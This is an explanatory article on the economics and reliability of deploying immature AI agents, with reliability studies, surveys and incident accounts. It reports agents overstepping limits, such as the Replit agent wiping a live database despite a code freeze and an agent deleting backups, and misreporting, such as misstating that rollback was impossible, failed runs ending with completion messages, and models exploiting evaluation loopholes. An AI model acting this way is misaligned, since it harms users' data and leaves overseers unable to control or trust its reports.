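# How deployment economics push firms to release immature AI agents

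## What an immature AI agent is and who decides to release it

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to carry out a task in several steps, with tools such as databases, web browsers or payment systems. An agent that handles refunds for a shop, for example, looks up the order, checks it against the refund policy, pays the money back and writes to the customer. A chatbot that only explains the policy is not an agent in this sense. Firms now use agents in customer service, software engineering, legal work and financial analysis.

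Some of these agents are immature, meaning that they still fail too often, or too badly, for the work they do. Firms release and deploy them anyway for largely economic reasons: who bears the cost of a failure, how soon a project must pay for itself, what rivals are doing, and how hard it is to give up something that has already cost a lot. An agent that fails often may even be profitable for the firm that uses it. The same economics can lead a firm to wait, test for longer or withdraw an agent.

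### Many steps and many runs

Developers and vendors usually describe an agent by its average success rate, the share of tasks it gets right. That figure can mislead, as two simple calculations show.

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and one wrong step makes the whole task fail. It will complete a ten-step task 90.4% of the time ($0.99^{10}$) and a fifty-step task 60.5% of the time. To complete a fifty-step task 90% of the time, it would need to get about 99.8% of steps right.

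This calculation assumes that errors occur independently, at a constant rate, and are never repaired. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered once they had gone wrong. Assuming a constant error rate would therefore make these agents look more reliable than they are. For programming agents, the calculation seems too pessimistic. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 100 programming tasks and found almost no relation between the number of steps in a run and its score. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 33 steps and Claude Opus 5.5 took 160, with similar results. Many of the extra steps were probably checks and repairs. The calculation works fairly well when a mistake is final, such as a payment to the wrong account,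 but poorly when the agent can test its own work.

Repetition has a similar effect. An agent that succeeds in 90% of its attempts at a task will succeed in all of eight attempts only 43% of the time ($0.9^8$). *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance of succeeding in all of k attempts, along with a test in which agents serve simulated customers. GPT-4o, then one of the best models, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 was below 25% in the retail part.

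The 43% applies to a single task, but agents with the same average over many tasks can differ in how consistently they succeed. Two agents might each get 90% of a firm's invoices right. Agent A fails at random, so only 43% of invoices would come out right eight times in a row. Agent B always fails on one kind of invoice, which makes up a tenth of the total, and handles the rest perfectly, so 90% would come out right every time. The firm can send that one kind to a clerk and leave the rest to agent B, but it would have to check all of agent A's work.

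That difference is one of reliability, meaning how consistently and predictably an agent works under varied conditions. Headline figures seldom measure it. The best-known measure of agents' progress, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* from the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, estimates the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time, with a second figure for 80%. Even an 80% success rate means one failure in five, which few firms would accept from an agent handling their accounts unsupervised.

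### Measuring reliability apart from success

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University, is the fullest attempt to measure reliability in its own right. It uses twelve measures, based on four dimensions of reliability drawn from aviation, nuclear power and other industries with long experience of dangerous failures.

An agent is consistent if it reaches the same result, by a similar route and at a similar cost, when someone repeats a task under the same conditions. It is robust if its success rate stays about as high when a tool breaks down, a database returns its fields in another order, or a user words the request differently. It is predictable if its stated confidence matches how often it is right and is higher for its right answers than for its wrong ones. The group define safety narrowly, as how often an agent breaks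 a rule and how much harm follows.

To measure consistency of outcomes, they ran each task several times and noted the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. Outcome consistency is the average of the tasks' scores, and a task with a success share of $p$ scores

$$(2p - 1)^2$$

A task scores 1 if the agent always passes it or always fails it. A task passed in four of five runs scores 0.36, one passed in three of five scores 0.04, and one passed in exactly half scores 0. Over many runs, agent A, which fails at random, would score about 0.64, and agent B would score 1. An earlier draft used a faulty formula that gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so the scores of 30% to 75% that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave in *New Paper*, their essay on the draft, are too low. The corrected scores in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* range from 0.55 to 0.87.

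The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 general assistant tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The group used only the 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks that had passed an audit for errors. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed data formats, and had each agent rate its confidence from 0 to 100 when it finished. A language model judged whether the agents had broken any rules.

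Accuracy climbed steadily over the 24 months. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Accuracy across the 15 agents in the tracker ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%. Overall reliability, the mean of the consistency, predictability and robustness scores, ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. The group leaves safety out of the mean because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still have a high average.

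Some parts of that total improved more than others. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on it, perhaps because larger models have more ways to do a task. Most agents coped with broken tools and altered formats, but some became less accurate when the same request was reworded. Agents' stated confidence moved closer to their true success rates, but it did not become a reliably better guide to which answers were right. The most accurate agent in Princeton's table scores 0.54 on that measure, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The newest models broke fewer rules, and their most common violation was still making incorrect charges and refunds.

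The scale partly determines how small the overall gain looks. An agent that fails steadily counts as consistent, so even the one with 16.7% accuracy gets 0.80 for outcome consistency, and no agent starts near zero. The least reliable agent falls short of a perfect score by 0.31 and the most reliable by 0.13, less than half as much. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of measures is subjective. They also used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold (the program that connects a model to its tools) for each. In the essay, they concede that extending their early results in a straight line would give full reliability in about three years, but they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before.

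### What newer models have changed

Developers have since released several stronger generations of models, some of which Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They gave 18 models 507 office tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and requests for access to internal software, and had each model try each task 20 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of attempts and the open-weight model Kimi-K3 in 57.4%. But GPT-6 Astra completed 231 tasks in all 20 attempts, compared with 68 for Kimi-K3. It also failed 147 tasks all 20 times, compared with 31 for Kimi-K3. GPT-6 Astra therefore resembles agent B and Kimi-K3 resembles agent A, and a firm that saw only their averages could not have told them apart.

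On harder tasks, even the leading models solve many more problems occasionally than they solve reliably. In October 2026, Vrdoljak and colleagues ran each of 100 programming tasks five times. Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once but only 9 every time, while GPT-6 Astra solved 36 at least once and 15 every time. The tasks were chosen to be difficult for current models, so the gap between occasional and consistent success is more informative than the totals, which don't indicate performance on everyday programming. Other tests found similar gaps. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), a test of programming inside a game engine, the success rate was about 31 points lower when success was required in all five runs rather than at least one. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them on every repeat.

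Agents look much better on narrower or easier work. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes two models that checked claims against technical datasheets and got all 25 right in every repeat. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the Princeton work, tested five agents on reproducing the results of published papers from their code. The agents succeeded 93% of the time, and the more accurate ones were also more consistent, as one would expect with so few failures. Their predictability lagged behind, because their stated confidence averaged 32% and was no better than chance at identifying the failures.

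Agents may be less robust than the Princeton scores suggest. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, added everyday problems to the agents' surroundings, such as a message from a third party who wants the task done differently, or an error that leaves it unclear whether a payment went through. Success rates fell steeply, most of all for the strongest models. The Princeton group had warned that its own tests covered only some of the disturbances agents meet in practice.

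### Ready for one job and unready for another

An agent is immature when its failures are too frequent or too severe for the task and the supervision it works under. The same agent can therefore be mature for one job and immature for another. An agent that handles 500 cases a day and gets 2% of them wrong makes ten errors a day. If it drafts replies to customers and a clerk reads every draft, the clerk has ten drafts to fix. If it deletes old customer records without supervision, the firm loses ten records a day that it meant to keep, and may not notice for months.

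Rabanser and colleagues distinguish augmentation, where a person reviews the agent's output before it takes effect, from automation, where the output is the final action. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable on its own. For high-stakes autonomous work, they estimate in the essay that unpredictable failures would stop mattering at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. This range is a judgement rather than a finding, and it would be far too strict for tasks where mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo.

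The cost of supervising an AI agent depends largely on how predictable its failures are. If the agent's stated confidence shows where it is likely to fail, people need to check only those cases. Otherwise, they have to check everything, or check a sample and accept the errors they miss.

A firm can also change the job instead of the agent. The agent that deletes records could mark them for a person to confirm, or the firm could keep deleted records for a month. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability to the Princeton dimensions for agents that act on the outside world. It also points out that most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic, so a short trial can easily miss the catastrophic ones.

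Someone still has to decide how much failure is acceptable. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that firms set minimum acceptable results before testing and keep the measures separate instead of combining them into one score. This seems wise because people who have already seen the results can usually find a standard the agent meets.

### Who decides, and what each party can see

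The developer trains the model, and the vendor sells an agent that runs on it. They decide whether to release the agent, which means offering it to customers. The deploying firm decides whether to deploy it, which means giving it real tasks. One company can fill all three roles, as when a developer uses its own coding agent.

The developer, the vendor and the deploying firm see different parts of the agent's failures. A developer has its own test results and can compare many versions of a model, but it seldom learns whether a particular refund in a customer's accounts was correct. A vendor can see crashes, tool errors and complaints across all its customers, as far as contracts and privacy rules allow. Only the deploying firm has the records that would show a refund went to the wrong person. But it sees only its own cases, often late, and cannot easily find out whether other buyers have the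 same problem.

Internal tests miss many failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite three systems that had seemed capable in internal assessments. A coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database against instructions, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City government chatbot gave businesses illegal advice.

Logs from live use are not much better, because a failed run often looks like a successful one. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had taken an action meant to change a record and then closed the conversation normally, and in 67% the last tool response showed no error either. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a study in which three quarters of failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete. A vendor that counts closed conversations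 would count most such failures as successes, and so would a deploying firm that never compares its records with what they should contain.

### Four terms from investment

For each of these parties, an agent is also an investment. Suppose a firm spends $120,000 to connect an agent to its accounts, test it and train staff, and then saves $10,000 a month. The payback period, the time until total benefits equal the cost, is twelve months.

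Net present value is the project's future benefits minus its future costs, with later amounts discounted because money next year is worth less than money now. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $10,000 that the firm saves three years from now counts as about $7,500.

A sunk cost is money the firm has already spent and cannot recover, such as the wages of the engineers who connected the agent. Logically, it should not affect whether the firm keeps the agent running.

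Option value is the value of keeping a decision open until the firm knows more. If the firm first tries the agent on one office's invoices for two months and the agent mishandles them, the firm can still drop the agent, having lost only a fraction of the $120,000.

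## How often firms deploy agents before they are ready

Nobody knows what share of firms have deployed immature agents. Estimating it would require knowing how often a representative sample of deployed agents fails and how much failure each firm can tolerate in the job it gave them. Few firms measure their agents' failure rates, and fewer publish them. The available evidence consists of surveys, mostly paid for by companies that sell products meant to fix the problem, one careful academic study of how teams run their agents, and a handful of public accidents. Many people who work with agents think their employer moved too fast, but most of the firms that researchers have studied closely keep their agents under tight control.

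### How many firms use agents at all

Estimates of how many firms have agents in production, meaning in live use on real work, differ more than tenfold. Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025) found that 95 of 1,837 respondents, about 5%, had them in production. Docker's *The State of Agentic AI Report* found that 60% of organisations did. Docker, which makes tools for software developers, says its figure may look high compared with the broader market because it deliberately surveyed developers, engineers and technical leaders.

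Different definitions of an agent account for some of the rest. Breunig (2025) points out in *Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption* that Google Cloud counted ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude as agents when it reported wide use. McKinsey excluded off-the-shelf tools, and fewer than 10% of its respondents had agents beyond the pilot stage. A survey that counts office chatbots will find many firms with agents, but it will provide little evidence of how many firms let agents act unsupervised, for example by issuing refunds.

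### Engineers who felt unprepared

Monte Carlo's *Agents in Production* (2026) comes closest to measuring whether firms deploy too early. Monte Carlo sells observability software, which lets engineers see what their data systems and AI agents are doing. It surveyed 260 engineers, architects and executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. The company's own summary, *New Monte Carlo Research* (Sekuj, 2026), reports that 64% said their organisation had deployed agents "faster than their teams felt fully prepared to support". Among engineers and developers, 75% said so.

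That wording describes the team's readiness, not the agent's. A team can be unprepared to support an agent that works well, for instance because nobody is on call at weekends, or well prepared for one that fails constantly. "Fully prepared" is also a strict standard. Engineers might give the same answer about a new payroll system, but Sekuj doesn't include such a comparison.

The respondents also had to decide for themselves what counted as prepared. Only 46% of builders (engineers and architects) said their organisation had documented, agreed criteria for when an agent is ready, compared with 58% of leaders. Many of those who felt rushed were therefore using their own standard, which may have been stricter or laxer than their managers' standard.

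Among builders who felt rushed, 36% could not disable or roll back a failing agent within minutes, and 63% had discovered an agent accessing data or systems they had not known about. Builders overall were more likely to learn of a failure from a customer's complaint (52%) or by inspecting the system by hand (42%) than from any automatic alarm. These answers are more worrying than builders' reports of feeling rushed, because an agent's maturity depends on the supervision it gets. An agent that nobody can stop quickly needs a much lower failure rate than one that a person watches as it works.

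It is unclear whether haste caused these problems, because Sekuj gives no matching figures for builders who did not feel rushed. Half of the senior leaders had also discovered an agent with access they had not known about. Of the rushed builders, 63% had found unexpected access and 70% expected to rebuild much of what they had shipped. Sekuj gives exactly the same two percentages for builders whose engineering team alone answers for failures. Where engineers and leaders shared the responsibility, the figures were 39% and 22%. The match may be a coincidence, or the summary may have attached one group's results to the other.

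Sekuj's article recommends clearer accountability and investment in tracing agents' actions, which is Monte Carlo's business. It does not argue for slower deployment.

### Agents that broke company policy

Other surveys record whether agents have misbehaved. In September 2026, The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* covered a Harris Poll survey of 685 chief information officers (CIOs) in eight countries. Dataiku, which sells software for building and governing AI systems, sponsored the survey. In the UK, 53% of CIOs had seen an agent break company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers, compared with 31% across all eight countries.

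The British figure probably comes from a small sample. An earlier Harris poll for Dataiku, reported by IT Brief, surveyed 600 CIOs at large companies, including 75 in the UK. If the later poll had a similar British group, 53% would be about 40 people, with a margin of error of around 11 percentage points. Even with that margin, the UK would be above the average. British agents may behave worse, British firms may use more of them, or British CIOs may be more willing to admit problems. Better detection seems less likely to explain the difference, because 68% of the British CIOs said they would need more than 24 hours to detect a malicious agent.

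Any question of this kind, which counts a firm after a single incident, reflects the number of agents as well as their quality. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of a serious breach per year, a firm with ten agents has about a 10% chance of at least one breach that year, and a firm with a hundred equally good agents has a 63% chance ($1 - 0.99^{100}$). As firms add agents, the share reporting an incident will rise even if every agent is slowly improving.

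What a survey counts matters at least as much. Kelly (2026), in *88% of UK firms have had an "agentic security incident"*, reported a figure from ServiceNow, which also sells software for managing agents, only a month after Dataiku's 53%. British firms are very unlikely to have deteriorated that much in a month, but a "security incident" could be much milder than a breach of policy that reaches customers. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reported an EMA survey that counted firms whose agents had gone beyond what the firm intended. Mills (2026), in *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*, reported a finding by the standards body BSI that three in four businesses had experienced an AI failure in the past year, but that covers AI of every kind.

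These surveys strongly suggest that misbehaving agents are not rare in large firms, but they can't show how often a given agent misbehaves or whether the firm was wrong to deploy it. An agent that breaks one rule in a million requests has misbehaved, yet its owner may reasonably be very pleased with it.

### Firms that keep agents in pilots

In 2026 research by Forrester, which sells research and advice to technology executives, unprepared firms tended to get stuck in pilots rather than deploy agents too early. IT Pro's *'Most enterprises are still unprepared to operationalize it'* reports that three quarters of the enterprise leaders Forrester surveyed said they were adopting agents, but only a small minority used them in their operations for anything beyond chatbots with a few agent-like features. The rest were largely still running pilots, limited trials that a firm can abandon at little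 cost. IT Pro doesn't give the sample size, the wording of the questions or a figure for the "small minority". It adds that Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, had found roughly half of firms stuck in pilots.

Forrester faults firms for starting to roll out agents before they can run them at scale, but a firm that finds it is unready and stays in a pilot has mostly avoided deploying too early. Surveys from late 2025 also suggest that firms are cautious about deployment. Fortune (2025) reported a Harvard Business Review survey in which 43% of respondents trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks and 39% restricted them to supervised or noncore work. Nine per cent had fully deployed agents. Gartner (2025), another research and advisory firm, found that only 15% of the IT application leaders it surveyed were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents.

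All of these answers come from executives describing their own caution. Finding out how firms actually restrain an agent requires asking the people who built it.

### How teams restrain the agents they deploy

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues from Berkeley, Stanford, IBM Research and elsewhere interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 agent builders online between April and November 2025. Fourteen of the teams had an agent in production, and six had one in a pilot that served real users. From the survey, the researchers kept the 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot. They call all of these systems "deployed".

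Of the 60 people who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five. Such short runs limit the compounding of errors that makes long tasks much harder than short ones. Sixteen of the 20 teams also fixed the order of the work in advance. One agent that prepares requests for insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each stage but can't reorder the stages. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and it did so in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can't reach live systems.

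The teams also restricted what agents could access. One agent investigates software faults and writes reports for engineers, but it can't change the live system. Other teams gave agents the same permissions as the employee using them, or ran automatic checks on an agent's changes before applying them. Many released agents to their own staff first, because errors do less damage inside the firm and an expert is available. Staff were the main users of 52% of the surveyed systems.

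Pan and colleagues ask how any agents reach production if reliability is the hardest problem in building them. They answer that teams narrow the job until the agent is good enough for it.

Human review was the most common way to check agents. Among the 31 respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% used it, 52% used another language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. Respondents could choose more than one method, so the 74% doesn't measure how many teams relied mainly on human review. In the interviews, though, the agent often proposed an action and a human expert made the final decision.

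The study also contains evidence of limited testing. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark, meaning a curated set of tasks with known correct answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, which give two versions to different users and compare the results. Only 39% of the surveyed systems had been compared with the software or staff they might replace. A team can carefully restrict what its agent may do and still have little idea how often the agent is wrong. Errors in some tasks also take time to discover. The team with the insurance agent learns of some errors only when a claim loses money or a patient's approval is late.

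It is unclear how far these results apply to other firms. The researchers began with companies in their own professional network and recruited survey respondents through agent-building events, an online course and social media. They also set out to study successful deployments, so teams whose agents had failed badly were less likely to be in the sample. Companies with something to hide could refuse an interview. Pan and colleagues warn against reading the figures as estimates of prevalence. Their interviews took place when Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3 were among the best models available, so firms may have loosened the limits since then.

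### Are firms becoming more cautious?

A more recent survey suggests that firms have tightened their controls on agents. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports two rounds of polling by the technology news site VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 75% said in July 2026 that they let agents make some changes to live systems with only automated tests as a check, or were working towards doing so within a year. That share fell to 56% in August, while the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

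The 56% includes 24% who were still working towards allowing such changes. The other 32% already allowed them, but only for specific agents or changes they considered low-risk.

The two samples are not properly comparable, because VentureBeat polled a separate, self-selected group of readers and panel members each month. The August group had 140 people, about 118 of whom worked at organisations that deploy autonomous agents. A larger share of the August group had the final say on buying AI (53%, up from 44%), but this can't explain the fall, because these buyers were more permissive than the other respondents. In July, 88% of them allowed unreviewed changes or were building towards them. If attitudes had stayed the same, the extra buyers should have raised the August total slightly, to about 77%. Instead, the share among buyers fell to 61%.

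Other differences between the groups could still explain the drop. In the same two polls, use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in a month. Large companies rarely adopt software that fast, so the jump suggests that VentureBeat reached a rather different set of firms in August. Attitudes may really have changed, but two more rounds with the same respondents would give much better evidence of that than a one-month drop.

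In a less publicised result from the August poll, 61% of respondents whose organisations test before deployment said that at least one agent or language-model feature had passed internal testing in the previous year and then caused a failure that customers saw. This figure also counts firms with at least one incident, so it has the weakness already described. It may still be more useful, because it shows that a firm can deploy an immature agent in good faith, after tests it believed were adequate. Some large companies have responded by watching agents more closely once they are live. *AI agents are going rogue* (Kell, 2026) names Cisco, Intuit, Workday and ServiceNow among those adding layers of oversight.

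### Two deleted databases

The best-known accident is the Replit deletion that Rabanser and colleagues cite. Replit's software lets people build applications by describing what they want. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using it to build an application and posting about the experience.

The agent could write code and run commands, including some on the live database. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, telling it to make no more changes without his permission. On about the ninth day, it ran a command that wiped the live database anyway, deleting records on roughly 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and recovered the records.

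Two safeguards were missing. Replit had not separated the development database, where mistakes are expected, from the one the live application used. The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and nothing in the software enforced it. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and said publicly that the company had begun to separate the two databases automatically. He also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change their code, and offered Lemkin a refund.

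The case is unusually well documented because the customer, Lemkin, was describing the project publicly and Replit's chief executive, Masad, responded publicly. It is an example of early release more than early deployment, because Lemkin was experimenting while Replit was selling an agent that could reach customers' live data. The changes Masad announced were also ordinary engineering practice and did not require a better model.

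A worse accident followed in April 2026, when, as Mills reports, a coding agent deleted a production database and all of its backups in nine seconds. No supervisor could have stepped in that quickly, so only limits set in advance would have helped, such as keeping the backups where the agent could not reach them. In the earlier accident, Lemkin recovered the data because a usable copy had survived.

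The UK's AI Security Institute listed the April deletion among 19 unsanctioned actions by AI that it logged in 2026. No one has published how many tasks agents ran that year, so the count doesn't show how common such actions are. The log must also miss many cases. If the 31% in Dataiku's poll is a simple share of its 685 respondents, about 210 CIOs had seen an agent break policy with consequences for the business, more than ten times the institute's count.

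Counting entries in public databases can overstate the number of incidents. The OECD's *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, is based on press coverage of a security vendor's survey. Its AI-generated text classifies it as a hazard because no harm had occurred. A simple count of entries would include this marketing survey alongside a destroyed database.

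### Whether economic pressure is the cause

Even where a firm clearly deployed too soon, the evidence seldom shows why. Sekuj writes that competitive pressure is very high and that firms also face consequences if they pause. But the company uses this claim to argue for buying better tools instead of slowing down, and it cites no survey result to support it. The gap between engineers and executives could arise because managers set dates that engineers can't meet, or because engineers are more cautious or see the faults more directly.

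In Pan and colleagues' survey, 80% of respondents with a deployed agent cited higher productivity as a reason for using one, 72% cited fewer hours of human work, and only 12% cited reducing risk. These economic motives would apply equally to a firm that waited another year. The difficulty of testing, which teams described in interviews, comes closer to explaining early release. Two teams needed months to collect and label the data for a proper test, and others found that clients' setups differed too much for a standard test to be of much use. Good testing is expensive, which gives firms a reason to do less of it even without close competition.

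According to Forrester, economics mostly holds firms back from deploying agents. IT Pro quotes Forrester analysts as saying that uncertain returns keep companies from moving past pilots, and that the cost of logging every autonomous action and defending it to an auditor is still too high. An agent that needs costly supervision may not be worth deploying. But skipping that supervision makes deployment more attractive, especially when someone else bears the consequences of the agent's mistakes.

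## When an unreliable agent is still profitable

A firm will pay to have an agent's work checked only if it expects the checks to save the firm itself more than they cost. If other people bear most of the damage from its mistakes, an unchecked agent that fails on one task in ten may earn the firm more than a careful employee would.

### The deploying firm's calculation

Suppose an agent gets a task right with probability $p$. A correct result is worth $v$ to the firm, and each attempt costs $c$ to run, whether or not it succeeds. An error that nobody catches does damage worth $L$. The firm pays for a fraction $s$ of that damage, which is its loss share, and other people bear the rest. Its average profit per task is

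$$pv - (1-p)sL - c$$

The firm can also have a person check each result before it takes effect. If a check costs $r$ and catches a fraction $d$ of the errors, the average profit becomes

$$pv - (1-p)(1-d)sL - c - r$$

The firm earns more with review than without it when

$$(1-p)\,d\,s\,L > r$$

The left-hand side is the firm's share of the damage that review prevents on an average task. Halving the loss share halves the value of review to the firm, even though review prevents the same amount of damage.

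### An example with numbers

Suppose an agent gets 90% of its tasks right. Each correct task is worth $10, each attempt costs $0.50, and each uncaught error does $60 of damage. A reviewer costs $2 per task and catches 80% of the errors. An employee doing the same work would earn the firm $3 per task, after subtracting wages and the cost of the employee's mistakes.

If the firm bears the whole loss, the unreviewed agent brings in an average of $9 per task, loses $6 to errors and costs $0.50 to run. That leaves $2.50, less than the firm would make with the employee. Review cuts the losses to $1.20 and raises profit to $5.30 after paying the reviewer, so the firm deploys the agent with review.

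If the firm bears only a quarter of the loss, errors cost it $1.50 per task without review and $0.30 with review. Review saves $1.20 but still costs $2, so the firm drops it and earns $7.00 instead of $6.20.

| Firm's loss share | Profit without review | Profit with review | Firm's choice | Value counting everyone's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2.50 | $5.30 | Review | $5.30 |
| 25% | $7.00 | $6.20 | No review | $2.50 |

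Dropping review gains the firm $0.80 per task and costs other people $3.60. With those losses included, the unreviewed agent produces less value than the employee, but it earns the firm more than twice as much. The quality of the agent and the reviewer is the same in both rows of the table. In this example, review pays for itself only if the firm bears at least 42% of the damage.

A firm that bears a smaller share of losses will also accept a less reliable agent. If it bears every loss, it would prefer the unreviewed agent to the employee only if the agent succeeded more than 90.7% of the time. That threshold drops to 74% if the firm bears a quarter of the losses and 35% if it bears none. The 35% figure is unrealistic, because a firm whose agent failed two times in three would soon lose customers, which is a loss to the firm, but the threshold still falls as the firm's share of losses falls.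 Greater reliability is also worth less to a firm that pays for little of the damage. With no review, one extra percentage point of success earns $0.70 per task if the firm bears every loss and $0.25 if it bears a quarter. This weakens the case for investing in safety over several years, even before considering any payback deadline.

The result is fairly sensitive to what happens after a reviewer catches an error. The formula assumes that a task with a caught error does no harm but earns nothing. If the reviewer could correct the error at no extra cost, review would be worth another $0.80 per task, and the firm with a 25% loss share would do equally well with or without it. Because corrections take time, that firm would still gain slightly by dropping review.

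### Better agents and less review

A firm that bears the whole loss will also stop reviewing once the agent is good enough. In the example, this happens at a success rate of about 95.8%. At 96%, the firm earns $6.70 per task without review and $6.62 with it.

The remaining errors can still be serious. An agent that handles 500 tasks a day and gets 96% of them right makes 20 errors a day, and each does as much damage as before. Reviewers would catch 16 of them and prevent $960 of damage, but they would cost $1,000, so dropping review is reasonable if the firm pays for all the damage.

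The success rate at which review stops paying for itself depends heavily on the damage per error. If each uncaught error did $600 of damage instead of $60, review would pay until the agent reached 99.6%. The threshold would be 99.9% at $2,500 per error and 99.999% at $250,000. Rabanser and colleagues estimate that unpredictable failures stop mattering somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%, so their estimate suits work in which one mistake costs thousands of dollars or more. With the original $60 of damage and a loss share of a quarter, a firm would stop reviewing at only 83.3%.

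All of this assumes that the firm knows how often its agent succeeds. If it believes the success rate is 96% when it is 90%, it drops review expecting to earn $6.70 per task but earns only $2.50, less than it would have earned with the employee. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that reliable safety testing before deployment has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed. A firm testing an agent on refunds may overestimate its success rate for a more ordinary reason, which is that the test cases may be easier than its customers' requests.

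### What the averages hide

The formula uses the average damage per error, which a firm can badly misjudge. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 errors do $10 of damage and the other does $50,000. The average is still about $60. A trial of 500 tasks would produce about 50 errors, with a 95% chance that none would be a $50,000 error. The firm would then conclude that the average error costs $10. Review would appear to save $0.80 per task and would cost $2, so even a firm that bears every loss would drop review.

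Errors can also come all at once. For example, the agent might handle 10,000 tasks a month, with a 10% chance each month that a database change makes it get every task wrong. In other months it works perfectly. Its average success rate is still 90%, but a bad month does $600,000 of damage. A firm with only $200,000 can pay for a third of that. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, because a court can order it to pay the full amount but cannot collect more than it has.

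Over many months, this firm would expect to pay $2 per task in compensation, compared with $6 if it could pay in full. A reviewer would probably notice a failure this complete and stop the agent within hours. But review would save the firm at most $2 per task and costs at least that much, so the firm has little financial reason to check the agent's work, even though the law may hold it liable for the full amount.

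The reviewer's catch rate may also change. The original example assumed 80%, but a firm that bears the whole loss would still be better off with review at any rate above about 33%. If the agent succeeds 95% of the time, that threshold rises to 67%. People who read a hundred correct results for every wrong one may well stop reading carefully, so the catch rate could fall as the agent improves. A reviewer who misunderstands the refund policy in the same way as the agent will miss the errors this causes, however carefully they read.

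### Customers who can leave and strangers who cannot

A firm has to estimate its loss share. It bears some damage automatically. For example, if an agent pays a supplier twice and the supplier keeps the extra payment, the firm loses that money. The firm bears other damage only if the people affected leave, complain or sue.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), an article on insurance and AI, reviews economic research on accidents, which distinguishes harm to a firm's customers from harm to third parties, who have no dealings with the firm. In the simplest models, customers pay less for a product they know to be dangerous, so the firm already has a financial reason to take care, and liability adds little. The less customers know about a product's safety, the further the firm's care tends to fall below the best level. Liability matters much more for harm to third parties,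 because they can't respond to the danger by refusing to buy.

Many errors by agents are hard for customers to notice, so firms are unlikely to lose business over them. For example, a customer who doesn't receive a refund may never learn that the shop's policy entitled them to one.

### The airline and its chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal had to decide who pays when a chatbot gives wrong advice. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date the ticket was issued. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights, applied within days and got no refund.

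Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. He held the airline responsible for everything on its website and found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also found that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

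The decision has limited weight. The tribunal handles small claims, and the legal magazine Business Law Today notes that it is not a court. The case also involved a chatbot that gave advice, rather than an agent that took actions. Air Canada relied on the terms of its tariff but did not produce the relevant part, so the decision leaves open whether contract terms could protect a firm that did produce them.

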